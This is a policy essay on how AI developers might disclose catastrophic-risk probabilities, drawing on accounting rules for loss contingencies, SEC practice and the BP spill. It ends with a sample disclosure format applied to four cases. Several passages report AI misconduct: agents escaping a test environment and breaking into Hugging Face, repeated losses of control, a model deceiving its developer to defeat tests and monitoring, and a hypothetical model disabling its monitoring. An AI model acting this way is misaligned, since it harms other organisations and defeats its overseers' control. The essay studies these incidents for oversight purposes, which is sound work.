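A 1 percent chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the same scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are obvious. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it released 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

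The safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory shows how hard such flaws can be to find. Physicists had calculated that the chance of the collider creating a dangerous form of matter that would destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. They relied partly on evidence that natural collisions of the same kind had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies in space. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this reasoning. If such collisions often destroyed planets, only people on the surviving planets could study the question, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, but the original argument was still unsound. The same gap makes humanity's clean record with AI weaker evidence that AI won't cause extinction.

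A flawed argument for a moderate estimate could overstate the risk as easily as understate it. If a developer's model gave a 10 percent risk, the same allowance for error would change it only to about 9.9 percent. But when the estimate is one in a million, almost any alternative is higher, so a flawed argument is more likely to have understated the risk.

The weakest part of the calculation is the risk of catastrophe if the argument is wrong. If that risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the total falls to about 1 in 90,000. If it is 10 percent, the total rises to about 1 in 1,000. The formula therefore cannot give an exact answer, but it can show when a claim is much too confident. A developer that publishes a one-in-a-million estimate should explain why its argument is so unlikely to be flawed.

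A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the total risk. If each argument has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a million. But the arguments in a developer's safety case may not be independent. A model that can deceive its developer might invalidate both the tests of its goals and the monitoring meant to catch it.

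Ord and colleagues also suggest checking a risk model against smaller, more common disasters. A developer that predicts catastrophic cyberattacks could use the same model to predict next year's ordinary losses from cybercrime. The FBI records these losses, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, so the prediction could soon be checked. An accurate prediction would not prove that the model was right about catastrophe, but a very inaccurate one would be a good reason to distrust it.

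### The case against publishing a number

Narayanan and Kapoor make the strongest case that published probabilities would mislead people. Readers tend to assume that a number comes from a reliable method, even when it is only a guess. If two people announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, a sensible listener would ask for their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI extinction have neither past cases nor a tested theory to support their numbers. They conclude that governments should not impose burdensome rules, such as limits on publishing model weights, based on numbers that nobody can justify to the people affected.

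A good track record would not solve the problem, because it is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill with rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same figures but never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under one common scoring method, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first had the better score. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that AI researchers' estimates are too high, since people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to enter the field.

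This is a strong objection to basing a law on a median of 3 percent. But it is also hard to show that a forecast is too optimistic. If the true risk were 1 percent a year, a developer that estimated it at one in a million would still have a 96 percent chance of getting through four years without a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection to public policy and accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions. A developer that releases a model has already decided that the risk is acceptable, whether or not it wrote down a probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this with the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. Those engineers had no large set of trials either. The essay argues that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable when someone has to choose, because doing nothing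 is also a risky choice.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, adds that probabilities make forecasters more accountable, because others can see who is consistently accurate about AI progress. The tournament results weaken this argument for long-term risks. The argument is stronger for the separate steps in a risk model, some of which people can measure.

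Leaving out the numbers would not remove the guesswork, because Anthropic's "very low" is also a judgment about an event without precedent. A developer can answer the worry about false authority by explaining which parts of its estimate come from data and which from judgment. For example, it can test how often its filters miss a request for help with a biological weapon, but it can only judge how likely a person who got that help would be to build and use the weapon. If it publishes both figures, a reader who thinks the second is ten times too low can multiply the overall estimate by ten.

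## What companies do when they may say a loss cannot be estimated

A developer that does not want to publish a probability or a range could instead say that it cannot make an estimate, as accounting rules allow companies to do for uncertain losses. SpaceX already does this for most of its lawsuits. American companies have had this option since 1975, and researchers have compared what companies wrote in their filings with what they later lost. The results give a fair idea of how AI developers would use the option.

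### What companies disclosed before they lost

Companies do not mention most lawsuits against them in their filings. *The scale and scope of corporate litigation exposure* (Billings, Petrovits and Wang, 2021) covers 75,421 federal suits against public companies from 2006 to 2016, excluding shareholder and personal injury suits. Defendants mentioned only 3 percent of these suits in an annual or quarterly report, and only 7.2 percent of those in which a judge or jury ruled against them.

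Most of the suits were probably too small or too weak to need disclosure, so these low rates don't prove that companies were hiding anything. *Insights on the Incidence, Disclosure, and Risk of Corporate Litigation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) extends the data to 178,334 suits and shows a more worrying trend. Among cases the company lost, the disclosure rate fell from 11.0 percent in 2010 to 4.4 percent in 2020.

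A better test is to start with losses that turned out to be large and check what companies had disclosed beforehand. *Litigation Disclosures Under SFAS No. 5* (Fesler and Hagler, 1989) did this for lawsuits and found that companies often disclosed nothing, even when the amounts were highly material. Desir, Fanning and Pfeiffer (2010) found something similar. According to Billings and colleagues, both studies found that some companies still disclosed nothing in the period immediately before a material lawsuit ended.

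*CEOs' Legal Expertise and Strategic Disclosures of Litigation Loss Contingencies* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2021) followed 850 lawsuits that each cost the defendant more than 0.5 percent of its total assets after insurance. Companies mentioned all but two before the cases ended. But the sample came from a database that mainly covers suits somebody has already disclosed to the SEC, so it was bound to contain few that companies had kept quiet about.

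Before the case ended, the company warned of a material loss, estimated the loss or reported an accrual in only 51 percent of the 850 cases. In the rest, investors could learn that a suit existed, but the company didn't warn them that it might be expensive. The average case lasted more than three years, so the companies had plenty of time to do so.

Some companies said that a case had no merit or was unlikely to have a material effect. At companies whose chief executive had no law degree, 27 percent of these optimistic statements concerned cases that ended in a material loss. Cases with material losses made up 26 percent of the whole sample, which also included 2,367 smaller losses, so investors could learn almost nothing from the optimistic statements.

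### What predicts silence

Companies are more open about what other people already know. Billings and colleagues found that a company was more likely to disclose a suit if the press had covered litigation against it or another party to the suit had disclosed it. An AI developer would probably also describe an incident in more detail if journalists had uncovered it than if only its own staff knew about it.

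A company's need for money can lead it to disclose more or less. Companies with more debt were less likely to disclose lawsuits, particularly ones they went on to lose, perhaps because they did not want to alarm their lenders. But in 1997, Barth, McNichols and Wilson studied 257 chemical, appliance, car and utility companies and found that those that more often raised money from the public disclosed more about their liabilities under Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up contaminated land. A developer that regularly sells shares or bonds may therefore disclose more than one that has a lot of debt and no plans to raise more money.

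Chen and colleagues found that chief executives with law degrees mentioned suits slightly earlier than others did, but were about 8.5 percentage points less likely to warn of a material loss. The difference was concentrated in the cases with the largest settlements relative to the company's size. By contrast, companies were more likely to warn of a loss if their general counsel, the head of the legal department, was among the five best-paid executives.

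### Why "cannot estimate" is often a bad sign

In *Disclosure of contingent legal liabilities*, Hennes (2014) studied employment discrimination cases. Companies gave few figures for the losses they expected, but those that said they could not estimate a loss were more likely to lose the case and tended to lose more money.

Companies may say a loss cannot be estimated because large, complicated cases are harder to estimate, or because they would rather not publish their estimate. In either case, a reader who treats "not estimable" as neutral will be too optimistic.

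The economist Ronald Dye explained in 1985 why this kind of silence can last. If readers knew that every company had an estimate, they would assume the worst about any company that withheld it, so nearly all would publish. But if some companies really have no estimate, others can withhold theirs without readers being able to tell the difference.

Suppose ten AI developers must either publish their five-year risk of catastrophe or tick a "not estimable" box. Five have no estimate, and readers put their average risk at 5 percent. The other five have estimates of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 percent. If the three with the lowest figures publish and the other two tick the box, the average risk among the seven silent developers is:

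((5 × 5%) + 7% + 9%) ÷ 7 ≈ 5.9%

The two developers hiding an estimate look safer than they are, so neither has a reason to publish. The developer with a 5 percent estimate does, because it would look riskier if it stayed silent. The "cannot be estimated" box therefore attracts the riskiest developers as well as those that really do not know.

### BP after Deepwater Horizon

BP's accounts show what a company can estimate after a disaster on a scale it has never faced. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started an 87-day oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP follows IAS 37, which is stricter than the US rules about when a company may say it cannot estimate a loss.

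In its accounts for 2010, BP recorded a charge of $40.9 billion before tax. It could estimate the main pollution penalty because US law set a maximum rate per barrel:

3.2 million barrels × $1,100 = about $3.5 billion

This estimate assumed that BP had not been grossly negligent. Gross negligence would have raised the maximum rate to $4,300 a barrel and the penalty to as much as $13.8 billion. BP recorded nothing for most of the damage to natural resources, for many civil claims or for fines under other laws, because it said it could not measure them reliably.

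| Item | BP's accounts for 2010 | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act penalty | About $3.5 billion | $5.5 billion, agreed in 2015 |
| Damage to natural resources | Mainly the cost of assessing the damage; the rest not estimable | $8.1 billion |
| Criminal case | Not estimable | $4 billion, agreed in 2012 |
| Total charge before tax | $40.9 billion | More than $65 billion by early 2018 |

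In July 2016, more than six years after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, BP announced that it could now estimate all its remaining material liabilities and put the total cost at $61.6 billion, which turned out to be too low.

BP's first-year figure of $40.9 billion was a little over 60 percent of the eventual cost. That is a large error, but investors were much better off with this figure than with a statement that the cost of the whole disaster could not be estimated. The figure would have misled them only if they had counted the missing items as zero.

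BP also gave investors a misleading estimate. During the spill, it told them that about 5,000 barrels a day were leaking, although some of its internal estimates were far higher, up to 146,000. In 2012 it agreed to pay $525 million to settle the SEC's charges of securities fraud. BP got into trouble because it held evidence that contradicted its figure, though other companies might take the case as a reason never to publish an estimate. A range that included the higher internal estimates would have been much easier to defend.

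### Why lawyers prefer silence

Plaintiffs can use a published estimate against the company. If a company reports an expected loss of $200 million on a lawsuit, the plaintiff has little reason to settle for less, and a jury might see the disclosure. In *Litigation Contingency Reporting* (Young and Carnall, 2011), a discussion between a defense lawyer and a senior SEC accountant, Young says an early FASB draft asked companies to predict whether they would lose and then "confess" in their financial statements.

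A company with many suits can reduce this problem by giving one total for all of them, as SpaceX does with its accruals. Carnall acknowledges that this is harder for a company with a single suit. A developer that had caused one enormous accident would have the same difficulty, because everyone would know what the total was for.

Lawyers also worry about privilege, the rule that keeps a client's confidential communications with a lawyer out of court. An auditor wants to know what the company's lawyers think of a case, but if they answer frankly, the company may lose the privilege and the plaintiff may get to read the answer. In late 1975 the two professions reached a compromise, sometimes called the treaty. Barrett (2002), in *Opportunities for Obtaining and Using Litigation Reserves and Disclosures*, traces three professional standards to it: an auditing standard on evidence about lawsuits,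 an American Bar Association policy on how lawyers answer auditors, and FAS 5.

Under the bar association's policy, a lawyer should estimate a loss for the auditor only if the estimate has just a slight chance of being inaccurate. FAS 5 requires much less, only a reasonable estimate or a range, so a lawyer can properly decline to give a figure even when the company should produce one. In practice, the company can cite the lack of a figure from its lawyers and write that it cannot estimate the loss. Fesler and Hagler suggest that privilege, along with the discretion FAS 5 leaves to companies, may explain why nondisclosure is so common.

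Accountants inside companies sometimes object. Carnall recalls that after he gave a speech to financial executives, the chief accounting officers of some very large companies told him they agreed with him but their lawyers would not let them touch the note on contingencies.

A lawyer quoted by Corporate Counsel Business Journal also warned that many estimates would turn out to be wrong, and that companies would then face claims that they had misled investors. But companies that stay silent run a similar risk. After an arbitrator ordered Starbucks to pay about $2.8 billion in a contract dispute with the food company Kraft, shareholders sued Starbucks for "grossly" understating the dispute, as Billings and colleagues describe.

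### How the SEC's staff push back

The SEC's staff check loss estimates in hindsight. Carnall explains that when a company announces a large settlement, they read its earlier filings to see whether it had warned investors. They also ask when the company recorded the loss and what event led it to do so. One company had spread an expected loss evenly over several quarters, which the staff considered wrong because each new charge had no event to justify it.

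The staff also reject the excuse that an estimate would lack precision or confidence, since the accounting standard requires neither. If a company has ten cases and can estimate only some of them, it should give a range for those and say it cannot estimate the others. If a fine depends on a formula, the staff may ask the company to disclose the variables so investors can calculate the exposure. The staff become more skeptical the longer a company maintains that it cannot estimate a loss.

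Deloitte reports that SEC staff still often challenge companies that record a material loss they had not previously disclosed. The SEC can also bring charges. In 2019 the drug company Mylan agreed to pay $30 million to settle charges over a government investigation into whether it had overcharged Medicaid for the EpiPen, an emergency allergy treatment. Mylan had warned investors that the government might disagree with how it classified the drug, even though officials had already told the company that they disagreed. Mylan had strong arguments in its defense, but Bloomberg Law's *SEC Mylan Settlement Shines Light on Disclosure of Litigation Contingencies* notes that a company can disclose a dispute while fighting it.

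Pressure from the SEC seems to increase disclosure while it lasts. Billings and colleagues found that a company was more likely to disclose its next lawsuit if the SEC had commented on its litigation disclosures before. The SEC sent the most letters about legal risks in 2010, the year disclosure of lost cases peaked, and both declined afterwards. Other things also changed in those years, so the drop in letters may not explain the whole decline in disclosure.

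A regulator could not check estimates of AI catastrophe this way without waiting for one, but it could work backwards from smaller incidents. After a model broke into an outside company's computers, for example, the regulator could ask whether the last risk report had mentioned that possibility and what the developer's staff had known at the time.

### Estimating in stages

Companies that pollute land are often very uncertain what the cleanup will cost. Under guidance that US accountants adopted in 1996, a company revises its estimate at certain stages, such as when regulators name it as a responsible party, when it begins to study the site and when it finishes the study.

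Suppose a company is responsible for a chemical leak beneath an old factory. Even while the total cost is uncertain, it must estimate whatever part it can. At first that is only the $2 million cost of studying the contamination, so it records that. Two years later, the study shows that the company must either seal the site for $15 million or dig out the soil for $60 million. If neither figure is a better estimate than the other, the company records $15 million for the cleanup and discloses a possible further $45 million. It adjusts the figure again when regulators choose a method.

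Deloitte's *Disclosure Considerations* sets out what the SEC's staff expect in the notes. A company may have to explain the "circumstances affecting the reliability and precision of loss estimates", its main assumptions and when it expects to pay. If it has investigated some sites more thoroughly than others, it should discuss how this affects the figures. If a further material loss is reasonably possible, the company cannot avoid these disclosures by saying it does not expect the cost to be material.

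AI developers could estimate in stages too. Suppose a developer finds, as Anthropic did, that its filters against bioweapon requests have been off for part of its traffic. It can quickly count the people who had unfiltered access. After searching its records, it can report how many of them asked for dangerous help and how often the model gave it. The chance that one of these people will build a weapon is much harder to estimate, but that doesn't justify withholding the earlier figures.

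### How lawsuits affect what AI developers say

AI developers know they have the same reasons for silence as other companies. As Chakravorti points out, Anthropic lists its own candor as a risk. It has warned investors that plaintiffs could use its statements about AI risk against it.

Within weeks, plaintiffs were using such statements against the companies. On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

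The suit weakens the argument that developers can safely publish a general estimate of catastrophic risk before an accident. Because the plaintiffs want a court order, an estimate would not set a minimum settlement price, but it could help them argue that the products are dangerous. A cautious lawyer would now probably advise a developer to tick "not estimable".

But a company that followed that advice would still have its executives' public warnings on record. In 2023 Dario Amodei estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilization, including through people misusing AI. If Anthropic now reported that nobody could estimate the risk, a plaintiff could quote both statements and ask which one the company believed. A developer would be better off explaining in its report how its own estimate relates to its executives' personal views.

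If AI developers behaved like other companies, many would say that losses from their largest risks cannot be estimated, and would repeat the same sentence every year. They would disclose a lot about incidents already in the news. A few would give figures, mostly developers whose figures were reassuring.

### Requiring reasons

The simplest remedy is to make a developer justify saying that a loss cannot be estimated. It would have to explain which part of the calculation is missing, what it has tried, which parts it can estimate and what evidence would let it estimate the rest. It would do this separately for each risk, so it could not cover them all with one sentence, as SpaceX does. The claim could also expire after a year unless the developer gave up-to-date reasons for repeating it.

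This would take little effort and would expose developers who say a loss cannot be estimated without having tried to estimate it. It would do less to stop those determined to avoid giving an estimate, because a lawyer can always write a paragraph about inherent uncertainty. A developer could also hide a serious risk among trivial ones. In an experiment, Fanning showed nonprofessional investors either one lawsuit that the company had a reasonable chance of losing or the same suit with three much weaker ones. Prospective investors who saw all four thought the company was at less risk from litigation than those who saw only the first. A regulator should therefore make developers list their catastrophic risks separately from minor ones.

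### Protecting honest estimates

A safe harbor protects a company from liability if the company meets certain conditions. The existing safe harbor for companies' forecasts does not cover the contingency note, as Cleary Gottlieb warned in 2008. SB 53's good-faith exception applies only to that law's ban on misleading statements. Neither rule would stop an accident victim from showing a developer's estimate to a jury.

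Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1998. Many companies did not want to say whether their computers would fail on January 1, 2000, because they feared that anything they said would end up in court. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act limited their liability for honest mistakes and, in many civil cases, prevented plaintiffs from using these statements as evidence that their contents were true. Companies also had to predict the effects of the year 2000 problem without any real precedent.

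A narrow safe harbor for AI would be worth having. A broad one could protect a company that saw a danger and ignored it, and victims of an accident may need a developer's records to show what it knew. In a US suit for damages over an air crash, plaintiffs cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause, but they can use its investigators' factual findings. An AI law could likewise protect the probability a developer publishes while leaving its test results and incident records available as evidence. A developer that knew its estimate was false, or had a higher one it did not disclose, should lose the protection.

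### Filing in confidence

Developers could instead send their estimates to a regulator and publish only a summary. They already do something like this in California for models they use internally. Plaintiffs would not see the figures, and the regulator could compare developers.

A company that shows a privileged document to a government agency can lose the privilege against everyone else, even if the agency keeps the document secret. Congress has made an exception for banks, which keep the privilege when they give documents to their supervisors, and could do the same for AI developers.

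A regulator could also ask for less than a full estimate. Since 2010 the US tax authority has required large companies to list the tax positions they are unsure of winning and rank them by size, without giving the amounts. A developer that could not estimate the probability of each catastrophic risk could probably still say which one it considered most serious.

The main drawback of confidential filing is that the public would have to trust the regulator, which might lack the staff to challenge a developer or face political pressure not to. It would work best for details that could help plaintiffs or attackers, but the option to file confidentially is a poor reason to keep the overall risk secret from the people exposed to it.

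### Having an outsider check

Outside auditors already review whether a company can estimate a loss, with mixed results. In a 1996 experiment that Fanning describes, Hackenbrack and Nelson asked auditors whether a client could reasonably estimate its uncollectible debts. All of them knew the client wanted the more aggressive accounting. When the audit firm faced a moderate risk of fines and lawsuits, the auditors tended to give the client what it wanted and interpreted "reasonably estimable" to justify it. When the risk was high, they used the same vague phrase to justify the cautious choice.

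Real companies show a similar pattern. In *Opportunistic Avoidance of Litigation Loss Accruals and the Mitigating Effects of Auditors* (2021), Huang, Lohwasser and colleagues found that companies on course to just meet analysts' profit forecasts were more likely to describe a lawsuit without recording a loss. This was less common when the auditor knew the industry or had experience with litigation, and more common when the company was an important source of the auditor's income. In an earlier study, Chen, Hou and colleagues found that companies with specialist auditors disclosed losses sooner when the press had not yet reported the case.

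An AI developer's auditor should therefore understand AI and not depend on the developer for much of its income. METR's staff at Anthropic and the assessors at OpenAI have the expertise, but the developers decide how much access to give them.

The auditor would need to find out whether the developer had an unpublished estimate, for example in a board memo, an insurance application or the minutes of the meeting that approved a model's release. It could do this without knowing the true probability of catastrophe. In the example with ten developers, this check would expose the two that were hiding figures of 7 and 9 percent. The five with no estimate could still say so, and readers would have more reason to believe them.

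## A disclosure format tested on four AI cases

The accounting categories would suit catastrophic risk better if developers had to state a percentage and a time period, count harm to the public, report even unlikely disasters and explain any missing estimate. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to use the accounting scale this way, so the format below is only an illustration, though it borrows from several earlier proposals.

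### Earlier proposals

The SEC already has a model for fast incident reports. Since 2023, a listed company that decides a cyberattack is material has had four business days to report it on Form 8-K, the SEC's form for urgent news. The company must also describe in its annual report how it manages cyber risk. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose the same two duties for AI, with machine-readable tags so that analysts can compare companies. They collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings about AI made since November 2022. Of those they could classify, two-thirds were positive in tone, and safety rarely came up.

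Their plan would require a report when an AI incident has a meaningful effect on the business, such as a model mispricing loans or an outage interrupting a service. That suits investors, but a model that escapes from a test and does little damage might have no such effect. A model that could help someone build a weapon would also have no such effect until someone used it. Strauss and colleagues deliberately leave out capabilities, which they consider too abstract a basis for reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private in October 2025, so the plan would also undo parts of the JOBS Act, a 2012 law that made it easier for large companies to raise money without reporting publicly. Anthropic has since filed its *Form S-1* (2026) and is heading for public reporting without that change.

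Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, want standard figures that insurers, investors and customers can use without being experts in AI. They list seven areas to standardize, including energy use, adversarial testing and the computing power a developer spends on safety work each quarter. Readers could easily compare such figures but could not use them to work out how likely a catastrophe is.

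Other proposals rely on audits. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that secrecy about testing and governance makes developers' safety claims hard to verify. It draws on nuclear power and aviation to propose a system of safety documentation and certification.

The closest forerunner may be a forum comment under a post by So8res about "apocalypse insurance" for AI. The commenter suggested adapting the international accounting standard for employee benefits to capture the cost of possible catastrophes, with outside auditors reviewing the figure periodically. Pension accounting puts a present value on payments decades away, but a company already owes those pensions, and actuaries have good data on how long people live.

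### Seven fields

In the illustrative format, a developer fills in seven fields for each risk.

| Field | What the developer enters |
|---|---|
| Event and victims | What would happen and who would suffer, under a standard name for the risk |
| Status | Harm has happened; the cause exists but no harm is known; or the cause does not exist yet |
| Severity | One of five bands, counting harm to everyone |
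| Likelihood | A percentage range for harm at least that severe, over one year and over ten; for a lawsuit, until the case ends |
| Estimability | A grade from A to D, with the evidence, and reasons if there is no estimate |
| What would change the entry | Observable events after which the developer must revise it |
| Who checked it | The outsiders involved, what they saw and what they could publish |

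The standard names could come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts AI risks into 24 types drawn from 74 earlier frameworks. *Unmitigated?* (2026) recommends it as a shared foundation for company disclosures, and notes that sustainability standards already have different requirements for different industries. A frontier developer would need to fill in an entry on biological weapons, while a retailer that uses AI to inspect returned goods could skip it.

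The severity bands use whichever measure gives the higher result:

| Band | Deaths | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 50 | Up to $1 billion |
| 2 | 51 to 10,000 | Up to $100 billion |
| 3 | Up to 1 million | Up to $10 trillion |
| 4 | Up to 800 million | More than $10 trillion |
| 5 | More than 800 million, about a tenth of humanity | Any amount |

Band 2 starts roughly at California's threshold for catastrophic risk, which also counts serious injuries. A developer must disclose any risk in band 2 or higher if it has evidence of how the harm could happen, even if the harm is very unlikely.

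The developer first gives the likelihood as a percentage, which determines the word. Below 15 percent is "remote", 15 to 70 percent is "reasonably possible" and anything higher is "probable". These cutoffs are close to the ones auditors use on average. If the range crosses a cutoff, the developer gives both words.

Accountants ask only whether a company can estimate the amount of a loss. This format has a grade for the size of the harm and another for its likelihood:

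- A: a contract, a law or a settlement fixes the figure, or the event has already happened;
- B: comparable past cases or repeated tests support a range;
- C: the range depends mainly on a model or on expert judgment;
- D: the developer has no estimate and explains which part is missing.

In the four cases, a dagger (†) marks values made up for illustration.

### A copyright claim

In January 2026 several music publishers, including Universal, filed a second copyright suit against Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs. They want more than $3 billion in potential statutory damages, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. That is what the legal maximum of $150,000 per work comes to. If Anthropic lost on every song, the ordinary minimum of $750 would give a far lower figure:

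20,000 × $150,000 = $3 billion

20,000 × $750 = $15 million

Anthropic's settlement with the authors came to about $3,000 per work, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025). At that rate, 20,000 songs would cost $60 million. But plaintiffs may insist on more. Sony Music Publishing argues in its own *Complaint* (2026), filed in August, that the $1.5 billion settlement is too small to deter a company of Anthropic's size.

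| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and victims | Alleged infringement of copyright in over 20,000 songs; music publishers |
| Status | The alleged conduct has happened; the suit is pending |
| Severity | Band 1† |
| Likelihood | Reasonably possible: 30% to 60%† by the end of the case |
| Estimability | Size of the award B†; likelihood C† |
| What would change the entry | A ruling on fair use, or on how many songs count |
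| Who checked it | The company's financial auditor† |

The accounting scale alone is enough for the publishers' case against Anthropic. The alleged conduct is in the past, the loss would fall on Anthropic, and a court or a settlement will end the uncertainty. An investor who reads "reasonably possible, $15 million to $3 billion" knows most of what matters, and disclosing a percentage could help the publishers in settlement talks.

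The severity field is slightly misleading here, because statutory damages don't require the publishers to prove how much money they lost and so are a poor measure of harm. If the developer entered a $3 billion award as damage, the case would move up to band 2, alongside an accident that killed 60 people, even if the publishers had lost far less. Developers should therefore leave ordinary lawsuits in the contingency note and use the longer format only for physical harm, damage to property and disruption of essential services.

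### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

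California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He argues that the company's practices are a public nuisance, and in the complaint he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." He wants a judge to make OpenAI change those practices, give up any profits from them and pay civil penalties. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem. Other claims may follow, since Alabama is also investigating and announced a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

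The accounting scale applies to the lawsuit because the break-in is an existing condition. Estimating the amount is much harder. California's unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, but the court decides what counts as one. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the maximum penalty would be $200,000. If the court instead found that OpenAI had misled 10 million† customers about its safeguards and counted each customer as a violation, the maximum would be $25 billion. OpenAI could reasonably decline to pick a figure but still tell investors the penalty rate and the competing ways to count violations.

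Hugging Face also asked OpenAI to provide $100 million in computing power for cyber defense across its community. OpenAI had not publicly agreed when eWeek published *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*. The request is for future defense work, so the sum is a poor measure of how much damage the break-in did.

An accountant would consider only the loss from the break-in. A safety regulator would also want to know whether a similar escape could do much more harm, so the format needs a second entry for that possibility.

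| Field | The break-in | A later escape with catastrophic results |
|---|---|---|
| Event and victims | Agents broke into another company; Hugging Face and possibly its partners or customers | Agents disrupt essential services; the public |
| Status | Harm has happened | The cause exists; no such harm is known |
| Severity | Band 1† | Band 2 or higher |
| Likelihood | Already happened | Remote: 0.1% to 2%† in one year. Remote to reasonably possible: 1% to 18%† in ten |
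| Estimability | Size B†; likelihood A | Size D†; likelihood C† |
| What would change the entry | Evidence that the agents took customers' data | Another escape, or one that monitoring missed |
| Who checked it | Three outside investigators, over six days at OpenAI | Nobody outside the company† |

The added fields are most useful in the second entry. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the break-in "a major warning shot" that might be the last. A contingency note would not convey that concern, even if it described the lawsuit perfectly. The count of 80 incidents also helps by showing how often the first step of a possible catastrophe occurs. It doesn't show how often the later steps would follow, and it depends on what OpenAI counts as losing control.

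The last field needs to state what the investigators examined as well as who they were. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days in total at OpenAI and studied how the agents behaved. METR also wants independent investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior and whether the developer's fixes would reliably work. Those could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If OpenAI wrote only "checked by METR", readers might think the investigators had answered those questions.

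### Help with a biological weapon

Suppose a developer has released a model that could give a novice useful help with a biological weapon, and it relies on filters to block such requests. It estimates that two people† a year will seriously seek the model's help with an attack, that the filters will miss 5 percent† of them, and that 1 percent† of those who get help will kill more than 50 people because of it. The annual risk is approximately:

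2 × 5% × 1% = 0.1%

Over ten years that is about 1 percent, still low enough for an accountant to leave out as remote.

The developer can measure the filters' failure rate by testing them, but it has to guess the other two numbers. Suppose it thinks that each guess could be too high or too low by a factor of ten. If both were wrong in the same direction, the risk could be anywhere from 0.001 to 10 percent a year. That is unlikely, however, and if the errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 26 (10 to the power of √2) either way:

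0.1% ÷ 26 ≈ 0.004%

0.1% × 26 = 2.6%

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and victims | An attacker uses the model's help to make a biological weapon; the public |
| Status | The cause exists; no such harm is known |
| Severity | Band 2 or higher |
| Likelihood | Remote: 0.004% to 2.6%† in one year. Remote to reasonably possible: 0.04% to 23%† in ten |
| Estimability | Size C†; likelihood C†, though tests support the filters' failure rate |
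| What would change the entry | A gap in the filters, a new way around them, or a more capable model |
| Who checked it | An outside laboratory tested the filters† but not the other two estimates |

The range is very wide, but readers can see which part comes from tests and put in their own figures for the rest. They can also see what happens if a safeguard fails. Suppose the developer discovers that a tenth of its traffic never went through the filters, a larger version of the gap Anthropic found in 2026. If attackers are as likely as anyone else to be in that tenth, the filters miss:

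(90% × 5%) + (10% × 100%) = 14.5%

The central estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.29 percent a year. Anthropic's scale has no rule for whether a risk that nearly triples should move from "very low" to "low", but under this format the developer would have to change the number and explain why.

The public version would need some redactions, because a list of requests that get past the filters would help an attacker. The failure rate would help much less.

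### Loss of control of a future model

The complaint against OpenAI quotes current and former employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A developer with the same concern about a model it planned to train next year could not disclose it in its contingency note, but could do so in the longer format.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
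| Event and victims | Humans permanently lose control of a model that acts against their interests; everyone |
| Status | The cause does not exist yet |
| Severity | Band 5 |
| Likelihood | Remote: 0.001% to 1%† in one year, 0.01% to 10%† in ten |
| Estimability | Size C†; likelihood D† if the developer cannot defend even this range |
| What would change the entry | A model disables its monitoring, hides its aims outside a test, or greatly speeds up AI research |
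| Who checked it | Outside evaluators reviewed the tests of current models† |

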